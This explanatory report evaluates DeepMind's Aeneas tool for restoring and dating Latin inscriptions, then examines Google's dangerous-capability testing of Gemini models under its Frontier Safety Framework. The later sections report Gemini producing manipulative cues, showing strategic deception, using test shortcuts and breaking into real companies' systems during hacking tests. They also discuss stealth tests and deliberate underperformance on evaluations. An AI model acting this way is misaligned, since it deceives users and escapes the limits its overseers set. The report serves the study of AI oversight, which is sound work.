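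The team was delighted. Alison Cooley, a co-author and an expert on the text, said in University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that Aeneas had "hedged its bets" just as scholars do. Assael said in Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* that this was "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty". Sommerschield called the result "Bang on" in a news report reproduced in Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text*.

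Cooley notes that the *Res Gestae* is full of exaggerations, irrelevant dates and misleading references to places, so putting it in the right few decades is an achievement. Matching the scholarly debate is much weaker evidence. If the text has a single date, one of the peaks is wrong. (Both could be partly right if Augustus wrote a version early and revised it later.) Circularity is a problem here too. If historians have dated similar documents by comparing them with the *Res Gestae*, their disagreement about it could reappear in Aeneas's prediction whichever side is right.

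The claim about modelling uncertainty needs a different test, using many securely dated inscriptions rather than a single one with no agreed date. When Aeneas gives a decade a probability of 30%, that decade should be correct about 30% of the time.

The parallels may be the more valuable result. Aeneas linked the *Res Gestae* to imperial legal texts, a connection that historians had not previously noted, according to Science News. Historians can read those texts and judge whether the resemblance means anything, whichever peak is right.

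### Assael's case for AI as an assistant

Assael wants systems like Aeneas to search inscriptions for parallels, and historians to weigh the predictions and decide which make sense. He told BBC News that no historian can assess parallels "in a matter of seconds across tens of thousands of inscriptions". He also said that AI will sometimes be wrong and that he does not think historians will expect otherwise.

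He had set out the reasoning at greater length in *Machine Learning for Ancient Languages* (Sommerschield, Assael and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 230 studies. Its main argument starts from the fact that the original wording, date and place of an ancient text may be lost for good, so researchers can only compare a model's output with what experts believe. Sommerschield and colleagues also acknowledge the problem of circularity and warn against treating predicted dates as objective. A high score therefore gives a historian limited reason to trust a particular answer. They conclude that computer scientists should work on making results easier to interpret "rather than on merely maximizing metrics". Aeneas's parallels are an attempt to do this.

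In the survey, Sommerschield and colleagues also argue that teams of historians and computer scientists produce better research, because they ask more worthwhile questions, design more thoughtful experiments and earn more trust from other scholars. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence. They name three examples of such work, including their own Ithaca paper, and do not measure whether mixed teams do better. They also complain that studies use such different datasets that the results are hard to compare, which makes it equally hard to compare the teams that produced them.

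The dating result is awkward for Assael's position but does not refute it. The study scored historians by how close their dates were to those already in the database. A historian who had good reasons to reject a conventional date would have counted as wrong, so the test could not detect one of the main things a historian might add. The result does undermine the simpler argument that people should stay involved because they make every answer more accurate. The case for an assistant is strongest in the search for parallels, where a bad result wastes only a few minutes and the historian can check each one much more easily than a predicted date.

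Outside scholars mostly shared Assael's view of what Aeneas is for. Mary Beard of Cambridge called it an "expert 'test run'" for AI in the study of Roman inscriptions and said it "promises to be transformative", according to Fine Books & Collections (2025). She reasoned that progress had depended on individual scholars' memory and guesswork. Jackie Baines and Edward Ross, of the University of Reading, told Science News that such tools leave researchers more time to make connections. Anne Rogerson, a Latin scholar at the University of Sydney, thought Aeneas would help less with a unique text, though she added that most inscriptions are formulaic.

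Evans, who works on ancient history at Macquarie University, also expects the search for parallels to become much faster and to let epigraphers work outside their usual regions and periods. He is less enthusiastic about restoration, which he thinks "probably has the least practical value for research" and can lead careless readers to unsafe conclusions. He says researchers must still check Aeneas's data against standard references and, ideally, the original objects.

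### Later tests on Latin

The Debrief reports that the writer Jason Colavito gave Aeneas about two-thirds of a complete first-century inscription from Germany. Aeneas identified the style and approximate date and filled in common words, but its names and numbers, which are often what a historian most wants to know, were "not even close". This was one informal trial, but the pattern makes sense because stock phrases recur across thousands of stones, whereas a particular soldier's name may appear on only one.

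Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test in August 2026, though not on Roman inscriptions. They used 1,184 legal documents written by notaries in Bologna between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries. They trained Aeneas further on most of the documents, then hid passages of undamaged text in others for Aeneas to restore, with gap lengths based on real damage. For comparison, they gave the same task to DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model. They didn't train DeepSeek further, but gave it a few examples and lists of words that often occur together in the documents.

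| Top-1 accuracy | Aeneas, length known | DeepSeek, length known | Aeneas, length unknown | DeepSeek, length unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening formulas | 68.4% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% |
| Main text | 50.1% | 26.3% | 22.8% | 23.5% |
| Closing section | 52.7% | 33.7% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Notary's summary notes | 40.9% | 14.8% | 19.5% | 14.6% |
| All | 50.7% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 23.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that formulaic sections are considerably easier to restore. This holds for the opening formulas, on which Aeneas scored 18 percentage points higher than on the main text, but hardly for the closing section, on which it scored less than three points higher. The closing section includes the names of witnesses, which may explain the small difference. The summary notes were the hardest to restore. Almost a fifth of their words occur only once in all such notes, compared with 7%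 in the main text, and the notes were also rarer in the training data.

Knowing the length of a gap matters more than DeepMind's figures suggest. DeepMind measured how often the right answer was among Aeneas's top 20 guesses, which fell by about a fifth when the length was unknown. In the Bologna documents, Aeneas's first guess was right less than half as often without the length. For gaps of more than seven characters, the accuracy of its first guess dropped from 29.1% to 6.1%, well below the 18.4% of LaTa, a language model trained on Latin and adapted to the same documents. A scholar who can measure the damage and estimate the number of missing letters therefore contributes a great deal to the result. This supports Assael's view better than the dating study does.

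A wrong answer can also look convincing. A specialist in old handwriting examined five of the documents and judged 13.3% of Aeneas's wrong answers plausible in grammar and meaning when the length of the gap was known. In one list of witnesses, the missing name was Gierard, and Aeneas offered Dominic, Lambert and Rambert. Zhang and colleagues reasonably count such answers as useful suggestions, since they identify the kind of word that is missing. But an editor who printed one of these names would put the wrong man in the historical record.

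In July 2026, Assael, Sommerschield and Zoi Tsangalidou of Google DeepMind released a tool that lets historians use Aeneas and Ithaca by conversing with Gemini, without writing code. Durham University (2026), where Sommerschield now works, reports case studies on a Latin tablet from Bath, an altar from Mainz and damaged Greek tablets from Dodona. These show what the tool can do but do not measure how often it is right. Google DeepMind acknowledges that language models must be "firmly grounded in evidence and expertise" to be reliable, and a historian using the tool has to check Gemini's account of the results as well as the results themselves.

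The historian Benjamin Breen makes a stronger claim than Assael about what such partnerships could achieve. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) argues that groups of historians working with the latest general models would make many advances, which he says was not true a year earlier. He also thinks the models do best on problems where someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Historians can rarely settle whether a restored inscription is correct unless another copy or the missing piece of the stone turns up.

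## Testing Gemini for dangerous capabilities

Historians can now use Ithaca and Aeneas, which do a few narrow jobs, through Gemini, a general-purpose model. The skills that make Gemini useful to a programmer or a chemist could also help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper that Assael co-wrote, found no strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0 but some early warning signs. This account relies mainly on Google's reports about its own models, not on that paper, so most of the results come from the company that built the system.

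### Assael's part

Assael is ninth of the 27 listed authors, but no source found describes what he contributed, and the paper is not a statement of his personal views. No source found records an advisory post in Greece or a public statement from him on AI risk or governance. The closest to such a statement is his 2016 reply to the worry that LipNet could be used for surveillance. He argued, in effect, that people need not fear a system that can't do the harmful thing. Google has used the same kind of argument to justify releasing Gemini models, but it applies only while a system lacks the harmful capability.

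### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could enable large-scale harm. Its main purpose is to give early warning. A developer that sees an ability coming has time to limit who can use the model, train it to refuse certain requests, and protect its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the trained network. The warning is much less useful after a theft, because anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

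A capability test measures the most a model can do. Testers ask outright for the harmful thing and give the model tools and many attempts. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do, such as how often it deceives a user without being told to. Capability matters more for misuse, because the user supplies the harmful intent. Propensity matters when the worry is that the model itself will act against the wishes of the people running it.

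Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes both kinds of test for manipulation. To measure propensity, Google had one chatbot play a user who was making a decision. Gemini either helped the user or had instructions to argue for one side, with a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Software then counted the manipulative cues. To measure effectiveness, Google recruited 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them and 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared their opinions before and after, and checked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

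Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help. It was not significantly better at changing people's minds, though both models beat the flashcards on most measures. Google based its safety judgement mainly on effectiveness, which makes sense for assessing misuse. But online volunteers discussing an assigned topic probably have little at stake, whereas the harm Google is trying to anticipate involves high-stakes decisions.

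### Gemini 1.0

Google's first results were mostly reassuring. The Gemini 1.0 models solved various entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning, and they were poor at spotting security flaws in code. They sometimes deceived or influenced human participants in conversation. Google also tested self-proliferation, the ability of a model acting on its own to acquire resources and improve itself, and the models were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. To test situational awareness, Google checked whether the models could work out facts about the computer system they were running on and change it when they had a reason to. Without hints, they generally failed to notice that they could do this.

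Several of these failures seem to have the same cause. The models could do single steps but could not plan a long series of them or identify available steps without help. Better models, or better software around the same model, can overcome that weakness.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A model that passes a test can do the task, unless it found a shortcut, but one that fails may only have had a poor prompt, missing tools or too few attempts. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google accepts that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google to get its models to do that.

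Google counts a hacking challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of solving the challenge in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2%, this is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200, so the same model will usually fail a short test and pass a long one. Even a model with a 5% success rate would fail about one in 13 tests of 50 attempts. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times and loses little by failing.

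Counting a challenge as "solved" after a single success is therefore the cautious choice, although the model may still fail it on most attempts.

A model could also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses this in a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

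### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, in May 2024. The rules centre on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for some low-risk releases to small groups, and tests later versions if they are substantially more capable.

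Because a failed test proves little, Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL. A model that crosses it might reach the CCL before the next full assessment, so Google must then study how close the model is and plan a response. Google says that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it applies safeguards accordingly. This rightly puts some of the burden on Google to show that the model is below the CCL. But Google also allows itself to respond to an alert by moving the threshold, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. That is reasonable when the threshold was badly placed, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was.

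The definitions have also changed. In early 2025, the CCL for help with cyberattacks required a model to cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Since version 3.0, in September 2025, it has required enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to check than a tenfold cut in cost. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Version 3.0 also added a CCL for harmful manipulation.

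The change affected at least one result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not cross the alert threshold, but Google had revised the rules in between, so the different results may reflect the revision as well as any difference between the models.

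Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. This second TCL repeats an earlier CCL almost word for word, but a model that reaches it no longer needs a safety case, a full argument that the risks are acceptably low. The change does not simply weaken the policy, because Google had treated the old CCL as exploratory and had set no explicit rule for what risk to accept. Google now promises periodic assessments of such models, including how it uses them internally.

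Critics have found the new levels unclear. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain, and that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. The second complaint seems more serious. Loss of human control sounds at least as bad as the harms that Google calls severe, so it is odd that Google puts it on the lower tier.

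Google can release a model that has reached a CCL if it judges that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. In making that judgment, it may consider whether another company's model is equally capable and less well protected. This reasoning is sound for a single release, which adds less risk when such a model already exists. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the safety standard for the rest.

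### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the CCLs, but its hacking ability had risen sharply. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes challenges that test skills real attacks require, such as gathering information about a target and staying hidden afterwards. The model solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges, which Google rates at the level of an experienced professional. This put it past the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within the next few months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

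On AI research, the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions to a set of engineering tasks. This did not trigger an alert because Google had deliberately set the threshold above human performance. The tasks need only a few hours and little background knowledge, and Google expected AI to catch up with people on such tasks first. This is a fair reason, but it means a model can be below the threshold and still beat experts at some of the tasks.

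In the stealth tests, the model had to achieve a devious goal without raising suspicion. In one, it handled customer-support tickets and could finish more of them by breaking company rules if an overseer did not catch it. On two other stealth challenges, it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, similar to human performance. It did much worse on situational awareness, failing all 50 attempts on 8 of the 11 challenges. Google considers both abilities necessary for serious harm of this kind, so the result depended on the model's weaker ability, situational awareness.

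Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing any of this. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the model's safety report was missing and that Google would not answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to US or British government evaluators. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared this to putting a car or plane on the market and looking into its safety later. Google's internal tests may have been sound at the time, but nobody outside the company could judge them.

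### Gemini 3 Pro

By November 2025, the hardest of Google's existing hacking challenges were nearly used up. Google again concluded that the model had reached no CCL:

| Area | Critical Capability Level, in brief | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but too little that was new or detailed |
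| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 complete attacks; above the alert threshold |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result | No significant gain in effectiveness over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Speeding up AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Well below the alert threshold |
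| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Well below the alert threshold |

The rise from 6 to 11 hard challenges is large, but some of it could come from more generous conditions, unless Google retested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same terms. Google allowed up to 200 attempts per challenge in this round, compared with 50 for the older model, and it now listed web search among Gemini 3 Pro's tools. Gemini 3 Pro also found an unintended shortcut in two of the challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both because they judged that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

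The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the cyber CCL rested largely on its failure to complete any of 13 new simulated attacks. Each attack requires a series of steps, such as exploring a network, breaking into one machine, mapping what lies behind it and breaking into another, whereas the older challenges each test a single difficult step.

A model can improve a lot and still get a zero of this kind. Suppose an attack has four steps and the model has a 50% chance at each. It will complete the whole attack only 6% of the time, but if its chance at each step rises to 90%, it will succeed 66% of the time. The CCL also concerns help for attackers, and a human attacker could take over wherever the model gets stuck. Google had similarly noted in *Gemini 2.5* that poor scores on older hacking challenges could rule out full automation but not useful help with other parts of an attack. Its security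 experts reviewed all the results before deciding about Gemini 3 Pro, and the decision must have depended heavily on their judgement.

In assessing weapons risks, Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial compared novices doing laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. This is better evidence than test questions alone because it measures what people manage to do, not just whether a model has some of the necessary knowledge. From this trial and its other tests, Google found no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would give people with limited resources enough help to cause severe harm. However, the trial used an older model, so it could not directly show how much more Gemini 3 Pro would help novices.

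The stealth results show why a low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, and on one stealth challenge it did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models. A newer and generally stronger model may have lost that ability, but it seems at least as likely that the test failed to bring it out.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare real-world situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its surroundings.

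### Gemini 4 Argon

Google confirmed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three real companies' systems during hacking tests that May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

Google launched its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, around the start of October. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that it went first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Finding such a flaw takes the same skill whether the user means to repair it or exploit it. A model that refuses all requests to find flaws is useless to defenders, so Google limited who could make them. The restricted launch suggests that Google took Argon's hacking ability seriously, but it does not by itself show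 whether the model reached the cyber CCL.

Google reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". These findings bear directly on the CCL for speeding up AI research. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had used a small set of engineering tasks as a proxy for that ability. Google's rules also allow it to use evidence of its own research progress, which is a more direct measure because a model could do well on short tasks without making a laboratory any faster. The drawback is that only Google can see how quickly its research is moving, whereas other researchers can rerun a public set of tasks.
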